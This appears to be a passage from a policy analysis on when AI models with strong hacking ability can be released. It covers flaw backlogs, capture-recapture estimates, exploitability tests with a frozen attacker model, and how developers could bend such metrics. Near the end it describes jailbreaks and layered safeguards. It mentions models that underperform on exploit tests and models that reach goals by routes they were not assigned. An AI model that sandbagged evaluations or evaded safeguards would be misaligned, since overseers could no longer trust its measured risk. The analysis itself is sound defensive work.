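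A backlog of vulnerabilities always depends on the model, the search budget and the part of the code searched. "Linux has no open root flaws" can only mean that a particular model, given a set budget and told where to look, has stopped finding them. If a rule for ending the defender-only period leaves out these details, each new restricted model will add to the flaws that defenders must fix before anyone may release the older one.

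### Stock and flow

The number of open flaws behaves like water in a bath. It depends on the level at the start, how fast new flaws come in and how fast repairs drain them away. If B is the number open now, a the number that finders add each month and r the number that maintainers fix, the backlog after t months is

B + (a − r)t

If a defender-only period lasts until the backlog clears, a modest error in forecasting how fast flaws are found or fixed can turn a short restriction into a permanent one. Suppose there are 10,000 open flaws and maintainers fix 2,500 a month. If 2,000 new flaws are found each month, the backlog clears in 20 months. At 2,400 a month, it takes 100 months, or more than eight years. At 3,000, the backlog grows by 500 a month and never clears.

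In Anthropic's open-source programme, reports still arrive faster than maintainers patch them. Maintainers were receiving about 25 verified reports a day in the spring and visibly fixing about 1.5, according to an analysis by the security vendor Tuskira in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). From 22 May to 2 November, the dashboard's totals rose by about 21 reports and three patches a day. The ratio of reports to patches fell from about 16 to one to less than seven to one, but the number of unpatched reports still grew by about 18 a day.

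Linux may be doing better. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created it, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". However, OpenAI was still sending its October findings in stages, so he had not yet received all of them.

The simple formula assumes an endless supply of flaws. Suppose instead that finders discover a fixed share of the remaining latent flaws each month and nobody adds new ones. If there are 10,000 latent flaws and finders discover 30% a month, they find 3,000 in the first month and 2,100 in the second, and the backlog of 10,000 clears in the eighth month. If there are 100,000 latent flaws and finders discover 3% a month, they also find 3,000 in the first month, but the backlog doesn't clear until the 26th month. The first month's figures are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them how long the restriction would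 last.

Even maintainers who fix every flaw promptly could never meet a rule that requires zero open flaws. If finders report 2,000 flaws a month and each takes half a month to fix, about 1,000 will be open at any time. Half a month is close to the two weeks that Anthropic says it takes, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again later. The share of marked fish in the second catch suggests how much of the population they caught the first time. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works for flaws if two teams search the same code independently. If the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

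N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams find 200 and 150 flaws, with 30 in common. The second team has found 30 of the first team's 200, or 15%. If its 150 flaws are also 15% of all the flaws, the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different flaws, so about 680 would still be undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. Two similar language models trained on much the same code break that assumption. For example, the program might have 1,000 flaws, of which both models can detect only the same 250. If one model finds 200 of these and the other finds 150, about 120 will be on both lists by chance alone, and the formula gives a total of 200 × 150 / 120 = 250. The lists contain 230 different flaws, so the teams would conclude that 20 remain, when the true number is 770.

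If the teams search different places, such as the kernel's networking code and its file systems, they will find almost none of the same vulnerabilities, and the estimate will instead be far too high. A careful estimate would use finders that work differently, such as a model, a fuzzer and a human team, all searching the same code.

Other people apparently knew of up to 403 of the 948 flaws found in OpenAI's Linux run, or 43%. If those people searched independently, they had found up to about 43% of all the kernel's flaws of this type. Estimating the total number of these flaws also requires knowing how many those people had found altogether, including any that OpenAI missed, and the accounts of the run don't give that number. Many of those people were presumably using AI models too, which would make any estimate too low because similar tools tend to find the same flaws.

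Anthropic now reports more cases in which several finders discover the same flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). That could mean that the supply of flaws is running out or that the finders are becoming more alike. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which jumped from two in September to well over 1,600 in November, don't show which. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines this kind of duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so the jump mostly shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, although Garrity takes it as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. VulnCheck gives a better example of earlier discovery by others, in which AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

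### Are flaws dense or sparse?

Security researchers were debating how many undiscovered flaws software contains long before language models. Each repair removes a larger share of what an attacker could find when flaws are sparse than when they are dense. Suppose a defender fixes 100 of a program's 120 flaws, and an attacker's method then picks one of the original 120 at random. The chance that the flaw is still open is 17%. If the program started with 10,000 flaws, the chance would be 99%.

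Eric Rescorla took a pessimistic view of vulnerability hunting in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He studied public records of vulnerabilities and found no clear evidence that programs were running out of them. If they are not running out, an attacker would probably never have discovered the flaw that a friendly researcher reports, and publishing it endangers everyone who is slow to patch. On this view, clearing a backlog may do very little good.

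Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They separated the flaws already in the first version they examined from those that later changes introduced. People reported the old flaws at a significantly lower rate over time, as one would expect if the supply were shrinking. But it shrank slowly. The median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years before anyone reported it, and some lasted much longer. The oldest flaw that Anthropic described at the launch of Mythos Preview was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, which must have been in the code for most of the study period.

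Later work measured how often two parties find the same flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 exploits for flaws that were not publicly known when the exploits' owners acquired them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and after one year outsiders had discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year. The two studies covered different kinds of flaws. Bug hunters who compete for the same rewards tend to search the same places, while the owners of a private stockpile probably prefer flaws that others will overlook.

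The overlap of up to 43% in the Linux run is much higher than either estimate, though it covers one busy month and is not an annual rate. It suggests that the flaws today's models can find easily are fairly sparse, since so many searchers find the same ones. The jump from 166 flaws to 948 suggests that many harder-to-find flaws remained. Both sides of the old dispute may be right, because the density of flaws may depend on who is looking. Defenders could then fix nearly everything one model can find and still leave many flaws for its successor to find.

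### From a patch to a patched machine

The dashboard's last stage is the maintainer's release of a patch, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean users have installed it. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to a fix running in a company's systems. Part of that time is spent waiting for the maintainer. Then vulnerability databases have to record the fix, and companies' scanners have to be updated to include it. Companies also test patches before installing them, because a stricter check on incoming data may reject input that used to work. This testing commonly takes two to six weeks, and longer for equipment with embedded software or in regulated industries.

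A single flaw can also require many updates. For example, a flaw in ImageMagick, a library that programs use to process images, can affect 18 or more packages that contain the library. The maintainer fixes the flaw once and the dashboard counts it once, but each package needs its own update.

The release of the last patch is a particularly bad time to end the period, because most users have not yet updated, and attackers can work out the flaws from the patches and use the newly released model to help build exploits. After its Linux run, OpenAI warned that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches should be assumed to have root access.

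Some vulnerable systems will never get a fix. The manufacturer of an old phone or router may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. A factory may run a controller that its operators are afraid to restart. The known backlog on these systems can only fall when someone replaces them or disconnects them from the network. A criterion that requires repairs on every affected system would therefore never be met.

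Anthropic expects repairs to run past its disclosure deadlines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. In November it was still holding serious reports that were more than 90 days old.

### How well the count tracks risk

A shorter backlog lowers x, the exposure in the earlier inequality, but a simple count weights every flaw equally. Garrity attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited two of them. Most attacks need only one good way in, so defenders could fix 400 of the 442 without hindering attackers. The number exploited is low partly because defenders found and fixed flaws before attackers had much chance to use them.

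Limiting the count to critical flaws doesn't solve the problem. A flaw that gives an ordinary Linux account root access typically scores about 7.8 out of 10, which is rated high rather than critical, because the attacker needs an account first. A rule that required zero critical flaws could therefore exclude nearly all of OpenAI's 948, even though any of them would be useful to an attacker who already has access to the system.

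Counting flaws also leaves out some of the best defensive work. In a study of 25 open-source projects, Anthropic argued that hunting flaws one by one never guarantees security, and that defenders should also reduce the amount of code that outsiders can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether its owner had switched that feature on. The maintainers' fix put some 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who has not logged in. This protects against every latent flaw in that code, but a backlog count would show at most one repair.

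### How people could bend the count

Severity ratings are the easiest thing to change, and honest assessors already disagree about them. Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' review. The model assessed one flaw as letting an attacker take over workflows across Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other software. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. They were probably right, since they know how people deploy their software. But anyone who wants a flaw off the critical list can use the same argument with less justification. If a rule relies on severity, an assessor with no stake in the result should set the rating before anyone knows how close the count is to the threshold.

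Merging reports also lowers the total. A reasonable grouping reduced OpenAI's 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws, and a broader one would have produced fewer. Anthropic's totals for reports sent and acknowledged fell in November because the company had marked duplicates and stopped counting them. It announced and explained the correction, but outsiders couldn't check whether each merged report was a duplicate.

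The count also improves when defenders stop looking for vulnerabilities. A developer that wants to release its model can cut the scanning budget in the last two months and let maintainers catch up. One that wants to prolong the restriction can scan a thousand neglected projects and point to the results. Either could justify its choice, since maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down and neglected projects do need attention. The rule should therefore fix the search effort in advance, for example as a stated amount of computing time each month on each program.

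Outsiders have difficulty verifying the totals because the details of unpatched flaws have to stay secret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's answer amounted to "trust us".

Anthropic's ledger is a partial remedy. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file describing the flaw. Changing one letter of the file would change the string completely, and nobody can work out the file from the string. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can then run the formula on it and confirm that the company had written the description by the day the hash appeared and has not changed it since.

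That makes it hard to invent old findings afterwards or to rewrite a severity rating. It doesn't show that a finding is real, that somebody has fixed it, or that the list is complete. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, against 37,966 candidates, and a company could leave out some flaws to make its backlog look smaller. The dates also need care, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was first listed. An outside auditor with access to the embargoed findings could check these points.

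### Narrower conditions than zero

"Zero open flaws" does not work as a criterion because new flaws keep appearing, stronger models find more, and some devices never get patched. Several narrower criteria avoid at least one of these problems.

| Condition | Can defenders meet it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No open flaws in any software | No | New findings never stop |
| No critical flaw open for more than 60 days in listed software | Yes, if repairs keep up with findings | Assessors can lower the severity |
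| Patches released for every serious flaw that a named model had found by a set date | Probably | Users may not have installed them |
| Those patches installed on 90% of systems that run the listed software | Yes for software that updates itself, doubtful for old devices | The last 10% may matter most |

The last two rows use a list of flaws frozen on a set date, such as 2 June 2026. Flaws found later go on a separate list, so the backlog can only shrink. The named list of software might include the main operating systems, browsers, encryption libraries and remote-access tools, because a flaw in any of them exposes many organisations. Someone other than the developer should choose the software list, since one made up of programs that update themselves overnight would produce a quick but rather meaningless success.

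The deployment share needs exact wording, because "each patch is on 90% of systems" is a much weaker criterion than "90% of systems have all the patches". If each of ten patches is missing from a random 10% of machines, independently of the others, only about 35% of machines have all ten. Makers of phones and browsers can see which version their users run. Researchers can scan the internet for servers, but Linux distributors often add a fix to an old version without changing its main version number, so a scan may report a patched machine as vulnerable.

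A fixed list of flaws leaves out those the model has not found yet, which attackers will look for on the day of release. An independent team could therefore search the listed software again with the model awaiting release, using the same budget as the first search. If the first search found 400 serious flaws and the second, run after the repairs, finds 20, defenders have removed most of what this model finds on that budget. The team should report its search settings with the second count, since attackers may spend more or build better tools around the model.

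The count of flaws depends on the model used to find them, but that isn't a problem for a release decision. Someone deciding whether to release Mythos Preview needs to know what Mythos Preview would find, while flaws that only GPT‑6 Cyber can find matter for the decision about GPT‑6 Cyber. Capture-recapture on two separate runs of the same model will underestimate the total number of flaws in a program, but the overlap between the runs gives a fair idea of how many that model could find if people kept running it.

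A rule could also reward a project's ability to respond. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that identifying flaws while ignoring the health of the projects that must fix them is likely to fail. It recommends assessments such as OpenSSF Scorecard, which checks, among other things, whether a project uses automated security tools and whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation. A more direct measure would be how long the project takes to ship a fix for a serious flaw, measured over its last 20 reports. A library with 30 open flaws and a team that ships fixes in four days is better prepared for a release than one with no open flaws and a single maintainer who is unavailable.

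## Falling measured exploitability

Exploitability is how often a specified attacker can compromise a specified target, and what resources that takes. A trigger based on it would end the defender-only period once attacks on a sample of systems fail often enough, however many flaws those systems still contain. Like the backlog, exploitability tracks x, the exposure in the earlier inequality, but testers measure it by trying to break in rather than by counting what needs repair.

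### Attacker, target, budget and time

The claim that Linux has become harder to exploit means little without a specified attacker and resources. Exploitability can be written as E(A, T, B, t), the chance that attacker A compromises target T within t hours on a budget of B dollars. If the attacker is an AI model, A includes the software around it and the instructions it receives. T includes the exact version of each program and the enabled defences.

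Changing only a test's time limit can change how capable models appear. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 898 known flaws and up to two hours to turn each into a working exploit, then let two of the models try for six hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 made nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview kept adding exploits well after the second hour, with no clear levelling off. A 30-minute test would have made the two look much closer than they are.

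A fall in exploitability is evidence of better defence only if the attacker stays the same while the target changes. Let A₀ and T₀ be the old attacker and the old target, and A₁ and T₁ the new ones. With the same budget and time throughout, the total change splits in two:

E(A₁, T₁) − E(A₀, T₀) = [E(A₀, T₁) − E(A₀, T₀)] + [E(A₁, T₁) − E(A₀, T₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the repairs on the old attacker, and the second is the effect of the attacker's improvement. Suppose the old model breaks into 30% of the unrepaired systems and 15% of the repaired ones, while its successor breaks into 35% of the repaired ones. The headline figure rises from 30% to 35%, although the repairs halved the old model's success rate.

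Firefox, for example, may have become safer against every older AI model while the newest one still found many flaws.

### Many flaws, few ways in

A system can have many flaws but hardly any usable attack paths, because many attacks require exploiting several flaws in sequence. Anthropic describes a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to escape two sandboxes, which limit what a program can access on the rest of the computer.

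An attacker might have to complete four steps to enter a system, with a choice of ten flaws to exploit at each step. If defenders fix all ten flaws at one step, no attack works, although 30 flaws remain. If they instead fix nine at every step, only four flaws remain, but an attacker can still get in. The second approach would look better on a backlog count, even though it takes more than three times as many fixes and fails to stop the attack.

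Exploitability also reflects defences that don't repair flaws. In the Linux example, a sandbox that keeps strangers from running code on a machine protects it from root flaws that nobody has found.

### Tests that compare attackers

Most published tests hold the targets fixed and change the model, so they measure attacking ability. In ExploitGym, the model gets the vulnerable program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the model has to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret string. A second AI agent checks that the model used the assigned flaw. The flaws come from ordinary programs (520), the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code (185) and the Linux kernel (193).

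In November 2026, OpenAI reported an ExploitGym score of 48.5% for GPT‑6 Cyber, compared with 32.1% for GPT‑5.6 Cyber. The increase came from a better attacker, since the targets did not become weaker between August and November.

Even as a measure of attackers, the scores may not be comparable over time. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 39.5% in June, and its successor scored 32.1% in November. Yet OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, from August, reports that the successor did better on this test. OpenAI probably changed the tasks or the conditions between June and November, so the lower score most likely reflects a harder test and isn't good evidence that exploitation became harder.

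FrontierCyber, a set of tests by Irregular, is closer to real attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the model gets a goal on a real system, with no planted flaw and no hint where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, the general-purpose model behind GPT‑6 Cyber, solved 86 of 226 challenges, and that GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 34 on the same snapshot of the tests.

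| Predicted difficulty | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did no worse on the challenges Irregular predicted would be hard than on those it predicted would be easy, so these predictions were a poor guide to what would stop the model. Whoever chooses targets for a release test should therefore try them out first. The zeros in the last row fit Irregular's conclusion that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

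FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. If Irregular reran GPT‑5.6 Sol in six months on the versions of those products in use by then, it would measure exploitability in the sense required for a trigger.

### Changing only the defences

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that held the attacker fixed. They first tested every model with standard defences switched off, then switched the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had succeeded on. One of the defences randomises where a program keeps its code and data in memory, so that an attacker can't predict the locations.

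| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 100% |

The defences are the same in every row. A tester using Opus 4.6 as the attacker would have reported that they stop everything, but with Mythos Preview the tester would have found that more than a quarter of the exploits survive. A fall in exploitability for a weak attacker can therefore be poor evidence of a fall for a strong one.

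The falls are also somewhat exaggerated. Each model had one attempt per task, and the second round included only tasks it had already solved. If a model solves a task half the time, it will fail half of the repeats even if the target has not changed. A fair comparison would run the model several times under both conditions and include the tasks it failed in the first round.

### Statistics from real attacks

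Another approach is to track which flaws criminals exploit. CISA, the US agency that got access to Mythos Preview in June, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It held nearly 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, about 245 of them added that year, up from fewer than 200 added in 2024. Flaws stay on the list, so the total can hardly fall, and a trigger would have to use the rate of additions. That rate rises when attackers exploit more flaws, but also when investigators get better at detecting exploitation.

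The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If every hospital installed a patch tonight, criminals might keep trying the old exploit for months, and the score could stay high even though every attack failed.

Researchers also track the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. The drop began well before the restricted models existed. It shows that attackers got faster, but it doesn't measure how many of the systems they tried were already patched.

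All these figures reflect both the attacker's effort and the defender's. The restriction itself also affects them, which is a worse problem if they are used as a trigger for ending it. By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic published. This could mean that the flaws are hard to use, that defenders fixed them in time, or that the people who would have exploited them don't have Mythos. Only the last of these changes on the day of release. A low number of attacks during a defender-only period is therefore weak evidence that the number would stay low afterwards, though a sudden rise would be good evidence that the restriction had stopped working.

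### The price of a Linux exploit

Security experts have long treated a rising price for exploits as a sign that software is getting safer. OpenAI's two searches of the Linux kernel show how the price can mislead. The July search cost $513,690 and found 166 root flaws, or about $3,095 per flaw. The October search cost $1,213,430 and found 948, or about $1,280 per flaw. The cost per flaw fell by 59% in three months, although developers had been hardening the kernel throughout.

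The difference came mostly from the attacker. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that both figures came from the same testing system running different models. The same effect appears in ExploitGym, where the targets did not change. An exploit there cost about $1,303 with Opus 4.6, $423 with GPT‑5.4 and $259 with GPT‑5.5, including the cost of failed attempts.

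The price also depends on the unit counted. October's agents built 1,169 working exploits for those 948 flaws, and Business Today reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. The same total cost comes to $1,038 per exploit, $1,280 per flaw or $2,064 per new flaw. A rule that uses a price has to specify the unit in advance, or each side will choose the one that favors its position.

OpenAI's comparison with the market deserves some scepticism. Help Net Security reports that hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a Linux root exploit, and that OpenAI used those prizes to derive a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million for its collection. That estimate counts the usual prize 948 times, but no contest would pay it that often. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report read like "guerilla marketing", but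 accepts that nobody should ignore the results.

OpenAI also tried the system on a hardened kernel with fewer parts exposed to attack, based on one that Google uses for a bug-hunting contest. The system produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,568 each, compared with $1,280 each on the ordinary kernel. This 23% difference may understate the effect of hardening, because OpenAI spent far more on the ordinary kernel. Searchers usually find the easiest flaws first, so the average cost per exploit tends to rise with spending. With a budget of only $32,936, the average on the ordinary kernel might have been well under $1,280.

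The most useful comparison is still missing.

| | July kernel | October kernel |
|---|---|---|
| July's model (GPT‑5.6 Sol) | 166 flaws for $513,690 | Missing |
| October's model (GPT‑6 Cyber) | Missing | 948 flaws for $1,213,430 |

OpenAI could fill the upper-right cell by running GPT‑5.6 Sol against the October kernel with July's budget and instructions. If it found 40 flaws, three months of repairs would have reduced the number it could find by about three-quarters. If it found 160, the repairs would have achieved almost nothing against it, because it would have found a new flaw for each one the developers fixed. The existing data are consistent with either result, and the two results would support opposite decisions about opening GPT‑5.6 Sol's cyber functions to everyone.

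The experiment needs nothing unusual, since every old version of the kernel is still available. Even a run with a tenth of the budget would be very informative, provided that OpenAI repeated it on the July kernel. A company launching a new model has little commercial reason to pay for another run of the old one, which may be why such results are rare.

### A test with a frozen attacker

A usable trigger would turn the missing Linux experiment into a routine. One version might work as follows.

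1. The developer freezes the model awaiting release, together with its tools and instructions, and switches its safeguards off.
2. An independent body draws a sample of systems and keeps it secret. It includes two copies of each, one with every available update and one in the state in which organisations typically run it.
3. The frozen model attacks the sample at the start of the defender-only period. Each attempt has the same budget, such as $200 and six hours.
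4. The testers store exact copies of these systems, then build new copies later with the updates that have appeared since.
5. The trigger fires when the model breaks into fewer than 10% of the typically updated systems, with enough attempts to rule out luck.

If the model fails against fully updated copies of systems but still gets into typical ones, patches exist but people haven't installed them. Finding more flaws won't help much in that case, and the developer should spend its money on getting updates installed. A trigger that used only the fully updated copies would end the defender-only period too early, because attackers choose their targets from the systems people actually run.

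An exploitability test needs systems that the frozen model can often break at the start, so that its success rate has room to fall, whereas a skill benchmark needs tasks that the best model often fails, so that later models have room to improve. On OpenAI's RemoteExploitBench, GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks against business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. The benchmark is therefore nearly useless for ranking stronger models, but it would be a good starting point for an exploitability test.

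The sample should also cover more than browsers and Linux. ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. In another test, the industrial security company Dragos put an OpenAI model on a mock power plant network with almost no information. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found two unknown flaws in software that engineers use for the relays that protect the grid. A sample without such equipment would not show how exploitable power companies are, and their safety is one of the main reasons for having a defender-only period.

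Unlike real attackers, a frozen model has no information about flaws published after its training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from the previous three months' vulnerabilities. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks, and some from familiarity with the old ones. As the frozen model's information ages, its success rate will drop even if defences don't improve. Testers can correct for this by letting the model search current public databases of flaws and patches, which updates its information without changing its skill.

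### How many attempts are enough

If the frozen model's true success rate falls from 20% to 10%, testers who make 20 attempts before the repairs and 20 after would expect four successes and then two. But there is about a 25% chance that the model would succeed at least as often after the repairs as before. And two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

A standard calculation gives the number of attempts needed. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p, it is

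n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each round. The figure 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference where none exists at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, n comes to 199. So the testers need about 200 attempts before the repairs and 200 after. At GPT‑5.5's average cost on ExploitGym, about $35 an attempt, the model's share of the bill would be some $14,000. Attacks on whole systems would cost more, but even at the full $200 for every attempt it would be $80,000, a fraction of what OpenAI spent on Linux in October.

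To rule out luck, the rule can require that the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result, lie below 10%. With 200 attempts, that means at most 11 successes, or 5.5%. If the true rate were 5%, the test would still produce more than 11 successes about 30% of the time, and defenders who had done enough would have to wait for the next round. More attempts would reduce that risk.

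Frequent testing creates the opposite error, a lucky pass. If the true rate stays at 10%, a single round has about a 1.7% chance of passing, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of 12 monthly rounds will. The rule should therefore set a few test dates in advance or require two passes in a row.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but ten attempts on one system are not, because a model that can break into a particular router will probably do so most of the time. With ten attempts on each of 20 systems and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same system, 200 attempts provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Testing 200 different systems once each is far better for learning about systems in general.

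### How people could bend the test

The easiest way to make the trigger fire early is to test with an attacker that underperforms. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 built seven exploits, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, largely because it often dismissed a flaw as unusable and stopped. A tester who accepted such behaviour would wrongly report excellent security. Leaving the safeguards on would reduce the number of exploits even further. GPT‑5.5 built none with OpenAI's default filters on. People with an incentive to break in, such as independent specialists who earn a bonus for each success, should prepare the frozen attacker's tools and instructions.

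A developer that wants to keep the restriction can instead weaken the targets. Irregular switched off the browser sandbox in one FrontierCyber challenge, and Astra then took over the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular discloses this and says that a complete attack would need another flaw. The setup is fine for testing skill, but a release test that used it would count a break-in that could not happen on an ordinary computer.

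A vendor that learns its remote-access product is in the sample may also block the particular steps that the frozen model tends to take, without fixing the underlying weakness. Keeping the sample secret helps, but testing still reveals some of it, because the testers have to tell vendors about any unknown flaws they find. The testers can also replace part of the sample each round and add a second model that works differently. In ExploitGym, only Mythos Preview exploited 56 of the 898 targets, and only GPT‑5.5 exploited another 26, so a patch that stops one model may not stop another.

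Then there are successes by an unassigned route, like 20 of the 200 in OpenAI's early Linux run. ExploitGym has many more such cases.

| Model | Secret strings retrieved | By the assigned flaw | By another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |

Wang and colleagues read several of these runs. Usually the model had found a better flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. Occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for a different one.

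ExploitGym rightly leaves out cases where a model succeeds through a different flaw from the one assigned, since it tests whether the model can exploit that particular flaw. An exploitability test should count them, because a break-in can harm a hospital whichever flaw the intruder uses. GPT‑5.5 succeeded on 13% of the targets under the ExploitGym rule, and on 23% if every route counts. Someone who wants an early release could therefore cut the measured rate by almost half by using ExploitGym's definition of success. Reviewers should exclude only routes that exist because of the test equipment, such as a badly configured container, and publish how many they excluded.

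Outsiders could verify much of this. The body that draws the sample can publish a hash of the sample's description, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws, and release the description after the final round. The attacking model is harder to check if its developer hosts it, because an unannounced change would alter the results. An open-weight model avoids that problem, since anyone can keep an identical copy. GLM‑5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, could serve as a second, public attacker. If exploitability fell much faster when measured with the developer's model than with the public one, an auditor would want to investigate the difference.

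### An ageing attacker or a finish line that moves

If every round of testing uses the same attacker model, that model becomes obsolete. By the time its success rate falls below the threshold, criminals may have something better, and the result will show only that the older model rarely succeeds. The natural remedy is to use the newest model in each round, but then the success rate may never fall low enough to end the defender-only period.

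By OpenAI's figures, GPT‑6 Cyber scored about 1.5 times as high on ExploitGym as the model it followed three months earlier. Suppose attackers improve at that pace and defenders remove a third of the successful attacks every three months. If the rate starts at 30%, a frozen attacker's success falls to 20%, then 13%, then 9%, and the trigger can fire after nine months or so. With an updated attacker, the two effects cancel (1.5 × ⅔ = 1), so the rate stays at 30% and never reaches the threshold while both sides keep up that pace, even if defenders do excellent work for years.

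The frozen attacker is the better choice, for the same reason as with the backlog. The decision concerns one particular model, and if only newer models can break into a system, that is a reason to restrict the newer models.

Two parts of the objection still hold. Once thousands of people can use the released model, they will build better tools around it than its developer did. The testers can allow for this by letting specialists improve the tools once, shortly before the final round, and by also running the improved version against the stored copies of the old systems to learn how much of any change came from the tools. A single improvement may delay the trigger, but it can't delay it repeatedly.

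Attackers can also combine models. The 56 targets that only Mythos Preview broke are a rough estimate of what its release would have added for an attacker who already had all the other models in the study. The estimate is probably too high, because some of those models might have succeeded on a second attempt. A more exact trigger would count only the systems that the model awaiting release can break and publicly available models can't. That number falls when defenders repair systems or public models catch up, and in either case the restriction protects fewer systems.

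Freezing the attacker doesn't guarantee that the defender-only period will end, either. If 15% of the sample consists of old routers and factory controllers that will never receive another update, and the model can break into all of them, the rate can't fall below 15% and a threshold of 10% can't be met. Leaving these devices out would hide a real danger, so it would be better to report them separately and apply the threshold to systems that can still be patched. Waiting longer doesn't make the other devices safer unless their owners replace them or take them off the network.

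## Safeguards strong enough for general release

Patching the world's software takes years, and a developer has little control over how fast attackers catch up. But it controls how its own model responds, so it could make the model safe to release by ensuring that attackers get little help from it. Anthropic chose this condition, writing when it announced Glasswing in April 2026 that it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy Mythos-class models safely, but first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

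Developers use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block either, and search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these defences. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours.

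Safeguards lower k, the harm per unit of exposure in the earlier inequality. This trigger can therefore be met before any hospital has patched its systems, so it can end the defender-only period sooner than waiting for repairs would. But if the safeguards fail after release, attackers will have as many vulnerable systems to break into as before.

### From "not yet" to "robust enough" in a week

On 2 June Anthropic still thought that no developer had good enough safeguards, and it described making them both strong and precise as a major challenge. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

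Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only people who already had Mythos Preview received it. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5.

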